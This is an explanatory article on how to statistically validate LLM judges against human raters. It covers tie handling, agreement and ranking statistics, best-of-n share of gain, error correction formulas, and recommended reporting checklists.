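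The tolerance accounts for an LLM being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The tolerance is therefore largest when a judge replaces the most expensive people, which makes sense for saving money but may not in medicine or law, where mistakes can do serious harm.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the tolerance. In an analysis of four LLMs on ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3, and almost none passed on any dataset when it was below 0.05.

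Ties enter the test in two ways. A verdict of "tie" is a label like any other, so a judge gets no credit for picking a winner when the remaining people called a tie. But *equal scores* in step 3 give both sides a point, which makes it easier to pass. Here are two invented results for 100 items:

| Judge closer to the others | Equal | Person closer to the others | ρ(judge) | ρ(person) | Difference |
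|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In both rows, the person was closer twice as often as the judge was. With a tolerance of 0.2, the judge wins in the first row (t = −2.5) but loses in the second. With a tolerance of 0.1, it loses in both.

Equal scores are harmless when the judge and the left-out human rater both match the other raters, but more worrying when neither does. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, adding more categories made the test easier to pass when the human raters were unreliable, because the judge and the left-out rater both tended to disagree with everyone else. They recommend a smaller tolerance in such cases and ask for human-human agreement to be reported with the result, so that nobody can make a judge look good by recruiting weak raters.

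Calderon and colleagues rank judges by the average of ρ(judge) over all the annotators, which they define as the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a random annotator. GPT-4o's average of 0.77 on MT-Bench includes ties, so it overstates how often GPT-4o did better than an annotator. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 66% of the time. Yet it didn't win against any of the three experts, even with a tolerance of 0.2. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompts tested. However, failing doesn't prove that a judge is worse than people, because the test requires evidence that the judge is good enough, and each expert had labelled only about 82 items.

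A judge's pass can be misleading when the labels are skewed. On a set of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave it nearly every time and passed on this criterion with an average of 0.87, while stronger models gave it about 30% of the time and averaged around 0.45. Across all four criteria, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues consider it a strength that their test detects the match in score distributions, and they offer a version that gives rare labels more weight. Without that weighting, a judge that gave every summary the top score would probably also pass.

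Nagl and colleagues used the test on their law judges, and two judges from different companies passed it when grading human-written solutions. Five graders shared the blind reviews, so each reviewed 27 solutions on average, slightly fewer than the 30 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for a t-test. In the benchmark, the judge mainly grades solutions written by LLMs, which a pass on human-written ones doesn't cover.

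### The human-likeness z-score

Han and colleagues use a simpler test in *Judge's Verdict*. Three people and a judge score the same answers as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers average the judge's kappas with the three people and compare the result with the kappas between the people:

z = (judge's average kappa − average human-human kappa) / standard deviation of the human-human kappas

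To earn either label, a judge must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. It is then "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of 54 judges, 36 met the correlation requirement. Of those 36, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

The test compares the judge with individuals, so the majority effect doesn't influence its kappas. Its weakness is that the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. If the human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.78 has a z of −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with 0.73 has a z of −0.9 and passes. A judge can therefore have a lower kappa and still count as human-like when agreement varies more between pairs of people.

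The number of judges that qualify also depends on the cut-off. Including the super-consistent judges, it rises from 18 at a cut-off of 0.5 to 27 at 1 and 33 at 1.96.

The published z-scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801. Qwen2.5-72B has a kappa of 0.785 and a z of +0.14, although a judge below the human average should have a negative z. Across the table, z reaches zero at a kappa of about 0.78. The paper says the human average varies with the judge in the group, but the formula uses only pairs of people. If z were measured from 0.801 with a similar standard deviation, none of the four super-consistent judges would still count as super-consistent, and roughly half of the 27 judges that qualified would probably fall below the human range.

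The middle verdict here, "partly right", plays a role similar to that of a tie in pairwise comparisons. The judge's final score is the average of its scores from two prompts, so it can fall halfway between two human scores, at 0.25 or 0.75. Researchers have to round such scores or count them as mismatches before calculating kappa, and either choice affects the z-score.

### Replacing one rating at a time

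The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label all the items, which crowdsourced data rarely provides. Omar and colleagues, including all three researchers behind that test, removed this requirement in November 2026. They draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the judge's, and measure how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. They repeat this on resampled items to allow for chance. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

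Alpha treats a tie as another label, so equal scores never count in favor of both sides. A judge that never gives that label lowers alpha wherever people agree on a tie.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on the 20 datasets. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Counting each judge's best result from up to five prompting methods raised the number to 95, though some of that increase may come from having several attempts. One dataset of labelled photographs also had known correct answers. On that dataset, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

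When people hardly agree, the test can pass a judge that answers at random. Three ratings form three pairs, and the two that include a random judge agree only by chance, so alpha falls by about two thirds. At a human alpha of 0.20, the loss is 0.13, which exceeds the 0.08 allowed. At the 0.118 from the plastics study, the loss is 0.079, which is within the 0.088 allowed. In simulations, random judges started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

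A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four LLMs passed when tested on ratings drawn from everyone. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Even then, the test would miss errors that the judge shares with every group, because human ratings are its only source of truth.

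## Whether agreement predicts usefulness

An LLM judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be of little use for a particular task. The two most common tasks are picking the best of several answers to one prompt and ranking models by their average performance. A judge may be good at one and bad at the other, and a single agreement figure can be misleading about both.

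### Picking the best of four answers

In best-of-n selection, a system generates several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg measured how much a GPT-5 judge helps with this choice. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two answers came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model.

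GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with a reference score for each answer and calculated how much of the possible gain GPT-5 captured:

share of gain = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

Suppose four answers have a quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so a judge whose picks average 0.78 captures about a quarter of the gain. GPT-5 did slightly worse than that:

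| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with equal scores | 67% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Agreement with half credit for ties | 55.2% |
| Prompts on which GPT-5 picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21% |

Random picks would find the best answer on 25% of prompts, and GPT-5 improved on that by less than 7 points. Someone who saw only the 0.47 or the 67.6% might have expected a moderately useful judge.

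### How pooling prompts raises the correlation

The correlation of 0.47 was computed on the pooled answers to all 5,000 prompts. Some prompts get weak answers from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference then score all four answers low. These shared low scores raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose among the four answers.

To separate the two effects, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

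r(prompt averages) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within prompts) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, so the prompt averages must contribute the other 0.41. A judge that gave all four answers to a prompt GPT-5's average score for that prompt would have a pooled correlation of about 0.48, as high as GPT-5's own, but it would tie every comparison and capture none of the gain.

The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide. It equals the share of gain if scores and quality are normally distributed within each prompt and no scores tie. When both are measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, an answer with a score of s has an expected quality of ρs, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation. The highest of four scores is on average as far above the mean as the highest of four qualities, so the quality of the judge's pick is on average ρ times as far above the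 mean as that of the best answer.

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges came within 6 points of this prediction:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

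Landesberg also rescaled the judges' scores to fit the reference better. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the share of gain, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which answer ranks first.

Pooling answers across prompts inflates the correlation less when answers to the same prompt differ widely. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30, a much smaller gap.

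Even when answers are compared within a prompt, the result depends on which answers the judge has to choose from. Each of the 5,000 prompts also had a fifth, deliberately bad answer. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, untied agreement from 67.6% to 88.2% and the share of gain from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the other four. In practice, the candidates often come from a single model and may be very similar. In a pilot with candidates from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 but captured only 2% of the gain, which is a rough estimate because the pilot had just 24 prompts.

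### How much ties cost

When the top answers tie, the system has to pick one of them at random. Landesberg tested how much this matters by having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both pointwise and pairwise:

| Measure | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with half credit | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

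Pairwise judging has only 6 points higher agreement than pointwise scoring on untied pairs, but nearly three times the share of gain. In every 100 pairs, pointwise scoring picked the right answer about 30 times and the wrong one 10 times, and tied the other 60. Pairwise judging was right about 78 times, wrong 18 times and tied 4 times.

Half-credit agreement captures this. With two answers, a correct choice gains half the quality gap compared with a random pick, a wrong choice loses half the gap, and a tie gains nothing on average. If every gap is the same size,

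share of gain = share right − share wrong = 2 × half-credit agreement − 1

This gives 21% and 61%, matching the published figures. With the tie-excluded figures, the same formula would give 50% and 62%, which would make the two methods look similar.

The close match suggests that the study gave every pair equal weight. Real gaps vary in size, and the pairwise judge's accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. Most of its mistakes were therefore on pairs where a wrong choice matters little, and its share of gain would probably be higher if large gaps counted for more.

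GPT-5 gave so many ties partly because it used only about 20 different scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in Landesberg's simulation only lowered the share of gain from 58% to 55%. The scores probably also cluster on a few of those levels. In a related sample that Sood analysed, 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85.

Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaker carries information about which answer is better. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for GPT-5's top score 99% of the time. Averaging five repeated scores for each answer cut this to 29%, but GPT-5 then picked the best answer only 3 percentage points more often.

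The advantage of pairwise judging may not hold for more than two answers. When judges compared all six pairs among four answers, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the gain, against 26% with pointwise scores. GPT-5 captured 69% with pairwise comparisons and 80% with pointwise scores. These tests used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from the 21% in the main test that the two are hardly comparable.

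The 7,000 pairs also include 500 with the deliberately bad answer. Both methods judged the same pairs, so the comparison between them is fair, but these 500 easy pairs raise both results. The reference score is a bigger uncertainty, because Landesberg took it as given from an earlier dataset. In Sood's related sample, GPT-5 produced the reference scores. If the same is true here, the study measures agreement with another model's verdicts rather than with people's.

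### Ranking models with unreliable verdicts

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models well, because random errors average out. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on 60% of questions, and the judge identifies the better answer 65% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will prefer A on

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of questions. With 100 questions, it ranks A first about 73% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it does so about 97% of the time, although its individual verdicts are no more accurate.

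*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) found a similar effect with contradictory verdicts. On 4–8% of prompts, GPT-4-Turbo preferred model A's answer to model B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. Averaging over all the prompts left no such cycles among 20 models.

Averaging over more questions doesn't remove bias. If the judge in the example is also biased toward B's style, and this lowers A's win rate by 4 percentage points to 49%, adding questions makes the wrong ranking more likely.

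Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show both effects. They gave five judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation based on pairs, here compares each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from human votes. The last column covers the 23 pairs of models with a human win rate at least 10 points away from 50%. It counts the pairs on which the judge couldn't reliably reproduce the human winner from samples of up to 100 verdicts:

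| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | Tau between model rankings | Unresolved pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

By the usual labels, Flash-Lite and Haiku have only "fair" agreement with people on single verdicts, yet their rankings are close to the human one. They needed just 25 verdicts to reproduce the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these judges' verdicts were less noisy than single votes. (The kappas are also lower than they might be, because Han and Kim left out human ties but kept the judges' ties, which then all count as disagreements.)

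The larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both rank Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, while human votes rank it seventh. This difference reflects bias, so collecting more verdicts from the same judges wouldn't bring their ranking closer to the human one. It doesn't prove the judges wrong, since Arena voters may reward presentation over correctness.

A judge that treats every model alike can still rank them wrongly. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), consistent treatment is enough to recover the ranking when answers have two possible scores, but not when they have three or more. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2, and the judge's only mistake is to give a 2 to half the answers that deserve a 1. A model whose answers all deserve a 1 then averages 1.5 instead of 1. A better model, with 60% of its answers deserving a 2 and the rest a 0, correctly averages 1.2 and ranks below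 it.

### Few models, far apart

A high correlation between rankings is also easier to reach when a study compares few models. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranks them at random gets a perfect correlation one time in 24. Nine models form 36 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the judge put two pairs in the wrong order. Han and Kim found that random errors alone could have produced any of their five taus, so they couldn't have detected the biases from the correlation alone.

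*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Imagine 20 models in four tiers of five. A judge that recognises the tiers but guesses the order within each will get all 150 pairs from different tiers right, and on average half of the 40 pairs within tiers:

tau = (170 − 20) / 190 = 0.79

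That is close to the best results in practice. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges rank 63 models by their answers to 500 prompts, and compared the rankings with human votes on similar prompts from Chatbot Arena. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of model pairs correctly. It could still have misordered many of the closest pairs. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

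Correlations fall sharply when only similar models count. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, studied benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. They calculated tau with the human ranking for all pairs of models, then only for pairs with similar benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
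|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A tau of 0.20 means about 60% of pairs are in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Two points is also about the size of the improvements researchers typically report on these benchmarks, so a correlation of 0.87 gives little support to a claim that a new training method has beaten an old one by that much.

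Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the human ranking of close models is uncertain too. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by keeping only pairs of models whose human ratings had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Across 18 models, it still found a sharp decline for almost every judge and method. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by 25 points when only pairs of models up to about 40 Arena rating points apart were kept. At a gap of 40 points, the better model should win about 56% of decided votes, so people can detect differences that the judge often misses.

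### Choosing a statistic for the job

The best judging method can also depend on what the judge is used for. In *JuStRank*, scoring answers one at a time ranked models better than comparing them with a fixed model's answers, even though this scoring produced many ties. A tie leaves the choice between two answers to one prompt to chance, but a ranking of models can still use all the other prompts.

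How researchers combine the scores also matters. When Gao and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-70B's scores on AlpacaEval prompts, the ranking had a tau of 0.40. Counting which model scored higher on each prompt raised tau to 0.73 with the same scores, because small differences between answers to the same prompt then had more influence.

Agreement on single items is an unreliable way to choose a judge for ranking. In Han and Kim's study, the judges with higher kappas also produced better rankings. But Gera and colleagues found that the judges most accurate on single pairs weren't always the best at ranking models. When Gao and colleagues compared judges against one set of human verdicts, the order of the judges changed substantially between comparing single verdicts and comparing the model rankings those verdicts produced.

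The statistic should therefore match the decision that the judge's verdicts will support:

| Job | Suitable statistic | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer to a prompt | Share of gain, or half-credit agreement on answers to the same prompt | Candidates that are easier to separate than those in real use |
| Find the weakest answers among many prompts | Pooled rank correlation | Differences in topic or difficulty that look like differences in quality |
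| Sort many models into broad tiers | Tau between model rankings | A few very weak models, or too few models |
| Decide whether a new model beats a similar one | Share of close pairs of models in the right order | Bias towards one of the two, and uncertain human rankings |

Pooled correlation is useful for finding weak answers in a chatbot's logs because the judge has to compare answers to different prompts. In Sood's sample, GPT-4.1-nano's scores put 73.6% of untied pairs in the same order as the reference, or 64.1% with half credit for ties. Each pair contained answers to different prompts, so the figures are relevant to searching logs but not to choosing which of two answers to show a user.

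## What a validation study should report

Readers can only match a statistic to a use if they know how the researchers calculated it, and few papers explain that fully.

### What papers report now

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers in May 2026, recording the kind of verdict the judge gave and the statistics used in each. Eleven papers dealt mainly with graded scores, seven with pairwise choices and three with yes-or-no verdicts. The other three covered panels of judges or several types of label. Some researchers excluded ties, invalid outputs and refusals, while others counted them under an ordinary label.

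The audit is limited to papers from 2023 and 2024, with three exceptions. The published coding has no separate column for tie handling, so there is no count to support the finding that researchers almost never present it as a deliberate choice. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't recalculate any scores, so their audit can't show how much the missing details matter.

Newer reviews are larger, but they show how often researchers validate a judge, not how they handled ties. Li and colleagues coded 134 healthcare studies published up to February 2026, recording the statistics, their values, the sample size and whether anyone had compared the judge with experts. Yang and colleagues collected similar details for text generation.

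Leaving out invalid outputs can change which judge looks better. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research integrity norms, compares two judges with the majority of three human annotators on 1,000 replies. The first judge agreed with the majority on 90.8% of the 997 replies for which it gave a valid verdict, and the second on 91.5% of 973. If invalid verdicts count as disagreements, the first judge scores higher, at 90.5% against 89.0%.

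*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports missing verdicts more openly. An LLM panel decided whether AI-written reviews had caught errors planted in scientific papers, and one of the researchers checked 144 of these decisions. The panel's verdicts were missing for 12 of them, and the panel and the researcher agreed on 127 of the other 132, or 96.2%. Because the paper gives these counts, a reader can work out that agreement on the full 144 would have been between 88% and 97%.

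### Two checklists

Rao and Callison-Burch turned their analysis into eleven recommendations:

1. Name the type of verdict before the statistic.
2. For yes-or-no verdicts, report only one of the five correlation coefficients that are then identical.
3. Report accuracy together with a measure that responds to differences in label rates, preferably Cohen's kappa.
4. Publish the table of human against judge verdicts, or at least precision and recall.
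5. List criteria on which one side always gave the same verdict, with their counts, and mark undefined statistics as not available.
6. State how every figure treats ties, abstentions and invalid outputs.
7. Report the rates of all three as results in their own right.
8. After exclusions, report coverage next to performance.
9. With three or more labels, state how serious each kind of disagreement is.
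10. State the level of averaging.
11. For a panel of judges, report one statistic for agreement within the panel and a separate table for each judge.

Norman and colleagues, who ran the study of 21 judges, propose a shorter protocol. It covers the judge's behaviour as well as the reporting:

1. Make kappa or Krippendorff's alpha the headline figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report how far the first position's win rate is from 50%.
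3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the judge's agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The second step can miss serious position bias when opposite biases cancel out. If a judge always picks the first answer on 20% of pairs and always picks the second on another 20%, the first position still wins 50% of the time, although 40% of the verdicts flip when the order is swapped. Researchers should therefore report the flip rate as well. The protocol also has no step for ties, and a kappa can be hard to interpret without one, as the study's own results on MT-Bench showed.

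### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A third proposal concerns the benchmark scores that a judge produces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Suppose a judge passes or fails answers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is

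θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 60% of a model's answers:

θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

A judge that passes 45 of 50 good answers and 15 of 50 bad ones passes 60 of the 100 answers in total.

The corrected score is less certain because researchers must estimate the two error rates from a sample with human labels. If the judge scored 1,000 answers and the labelled sample had 100 good and 100 bad answers, the method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 60%. The usual interval around the raw 60% would be narrower, at 57% to 63%, but it excludes the corrected value.

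Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes to estimate the error rates. It brought the average error in the models' win rates close to zero. Its effect on the ranking depended on the judge:

| Judge | Share of votes used for the correction | Exact ranking recovered, raw scores | Exact ranking recovered, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
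| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise.

Sometimes it is better to estimate the score from the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can beat this simpler method, however many answers it scores. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

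The correction also works with three verdicts, but ties can make it very unstable. In the running table of 100 comparisons, the judge calls a tie on 15% of the pairs where the human picked a winner and on 20% of the pairs where the human called a tie. If the judge ties 16% of a new set, the corrected human tie rate is 20%, but if it ties 17%, the corrected rate is 40%. No formula can recover much from the judge's ties because they contain so little information about human ties. Lee and colleagues treat each Arena vote as a choice between two answers and don't explain what they did with tied votes.

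Estimating the error rates once and reusing them for several models can also mislead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened the gap to 33 points, and the confidence interval for Gemma's lead was entirely below zero.

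The correction failed because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J, the denominator in the formula, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ did better. It starts with each model's accuracy according to the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's scores, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. This correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was too large.

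Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and J for each judge, and the difference in J between the models, all with confidence intervals. He also recommends stating whether the scores are corrected, treating estimates for one model separately from comparisons, describing the labelled sample, explaining which sources of randomness the intervals cover, and making weaker claims when these checks look bad. Following this advice requires human labels for every model, at least at first, so a shared correction saves much less labelling work.

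### Where the proposals disagree

**One headline statistic or the full table.** Norman and colleagues want kappa as the headline, while Rao and Callison-Burch want the table published beside any single figure. The table is more useful because anyone can calculate kappa from it, but nobody can reconstruct the table from kappa. The difference matters in practice. Suppose two judges each check 100 replies:

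| | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 5 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0.64 | 75% |
| Strict judge | 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 | 97% |

The first row is an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, and the second swaps its numbers of false positives and false negatives. Both judges have the same kappa and the same accuracy, although one misses half of the violations and the other catches them all.

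**Kappa or balanced accuracy.** Balanced accuracy does separate these two judges. Collot and colleagues recommend it over kappa, which Rao and Callison-Burch prefer.

Balanced accuracy requires human labels that are good enough to treat as correct, while kappa suits labels that come from one fallible rater among several. The same judge often scores higher on both. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, two judges have balanced accuracies of 61% and 60%, and the kappas calculated from their counts are 0.30 and 0.29.

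Norman and colleagues ask for at least two benchmarks, but their own results give reason to doubt that two are enough. If a judge can fall 15 places between two general benchmarks, its results on both may be a poor guide to its performance on the task at hand.

A judge's agreement with humans can also vary within one task. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares LLM-written reports on humanitarian emergencies with reports by professionals. One judge, Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 with human labels on items from the professional reports but only 0.47 on items from the machine-written ones. A researcher who validated Luna only on the professional reports would have overestimated its agreement with humans on the machine-written ones. The validation sample should therefore come from the outputs that the judge will grade, with public benchmarks as a supplement.

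### A minimum report

The table below combines the published recommendations with others that follow from the evidence on ties, thresholds and human agreement. "Inferred" marks recommendations that neither checklist contains.

| What to report | Reason | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The three-way table of counts | Readers can recalculate most statistics and see which way the judge errs | Published: Rao and Callison-Burch |
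| Rates of ties and invalid outputs for each side | The same agreement means less if the judge leaves many items undecided | Published: Rao and Callison-Burch |
| How the ties arose | A flipped verdict is a failure, while a stated tie may be correct | Inferred |
| All-pairs agreement beside any tie-excluded figure | Two judges can look equal once their ties are gone | Inferred |
| Whose ties the researchers removed, and the coverage | "Ties excluded" can mean three different calculations | Published: Rao and Callison-Burch |
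| Any threshold, fixed in advance, with results at several values | Agreement usually rises as the threshold removes close pairs | Inferred |
| One chance-corrected or rank statistic that suits the judge's job | A good ranker may be a poor selector, and the reverse | Kappa published by both checklists; matching it to the job inferred |
| Human-human agreement on the same items under the same rules | The judge's figure has no fixed meaning without it | Human figure published by Calderon and colleagues; identical tie rules inferred |
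| Confidence intervals that resample whole prompts | Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent | Published: Rao and Callison-Burch |
| The level of averaging | Pooling can hide a criterion on which the judge fails | Published: Rao and Callison-Burch |

Most of this costs nothing extra, because researchers already have the counts. The main expense is a second human rater.

Rao and Callison-Burch's study of bibliographic errors reports 80.4% agreement between the judge and the human, and also publishes a table of their labels. In 44 of the 102 disagreements, the judge labelled a field as invented where the human called it partly correct, and the opposite happened once. The table shows that the judge was clearly harsher than the human, which neither the percentage nor the kappa of 0.67 reveals. The study also checked that the ranking of the models stayed the same when it used only the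 fields that a program could grade without the judge. Where such a check is possible, it tests the paper's conclusion more directly than any agreement statistic.

Researchers should choose the statistic as well as the threshold before seeing the results. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* had a planned pass mark of 0.7. All four judges reached it on raw agreement, the statistic in the scoring code, but only one reached it on kappa. The paper reports both statistics and puts more trust in the results from the judge that passed on both. Choosing the statistic afterwards would have let researchers declare either one judge or four valid.

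A study that counts close scores as agreement should also report a stricter measure. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, reports that the judge and human experts were within one point of each other on 100% of severity ratings, but kappa was only 0.33. The paper describes the disagreements as "strictly minor boundary cases", but only 75.7% of novelty ratings were within one point.

When agreement among humans is the benchmark for a judge, calculating both agreement figures by the same rules matters as much as using the same items. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports higher agreement between its judge and people than among the people. It attributes this to comparing the judge with the average of three ratings, but comparing people with each other individually.

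### The level of averaging

Many judges check an answer against several criteria, such as whether it is polite and whether it cites a source. Researchers can calculate the agreement statistic from all the decisions pooled together, from each criterion separately before averaging the results, or from a single verdict per answer that combines the criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. Answers meet the first 80% of the time, and the judge has a kappa of 0.9 on it. They meet the second 5% of the time, and the judge has a kappa of 0.2. The average over criteria is

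(0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55

Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85. (The exact value depends on how often the judge says that a criterion is met. It is 0.89 if the judge does so as often as the human.)

The pooled kappa is high partly because the two criteria have such different base rates. Imagine a judge that never reads the answers and always passes the first criterion and fails the second. Its kappa is 0 on each. But it is right on 80% and 95% of the decisions, or 87.5% overall, and it passes half of all decisions, so chance agreement is 50%:

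pooled kappa = (0.875 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.75

Pooling ratings across criteria raises this judge's kappa because its ratings reflect which criterion is usually met. Averaging the kappas for each criterion avoids this problem, but reporting them separately is better because it shows on which criteria the judge fails.

The right level for measuring agreement also depends on which labels the paper's results use. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each final label, so human raters checked the final labels. Most of the judge's decisions could be correct while many of the final labels are wrong. If a label needs three independent decisions that are each right 90% of the time, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

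### Confidence intervals

An ordinary confidence interval treats every comparison as a separate piece of evidence. Comparisons from the same prompt often succeed or fail together, however, because a judge that misunderstands a question may get every answer to it wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows when the clusters are prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
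2. Keep all the comparisons that belong to each drawn prompt, and count them twice if the prompt comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the agreement statistic.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

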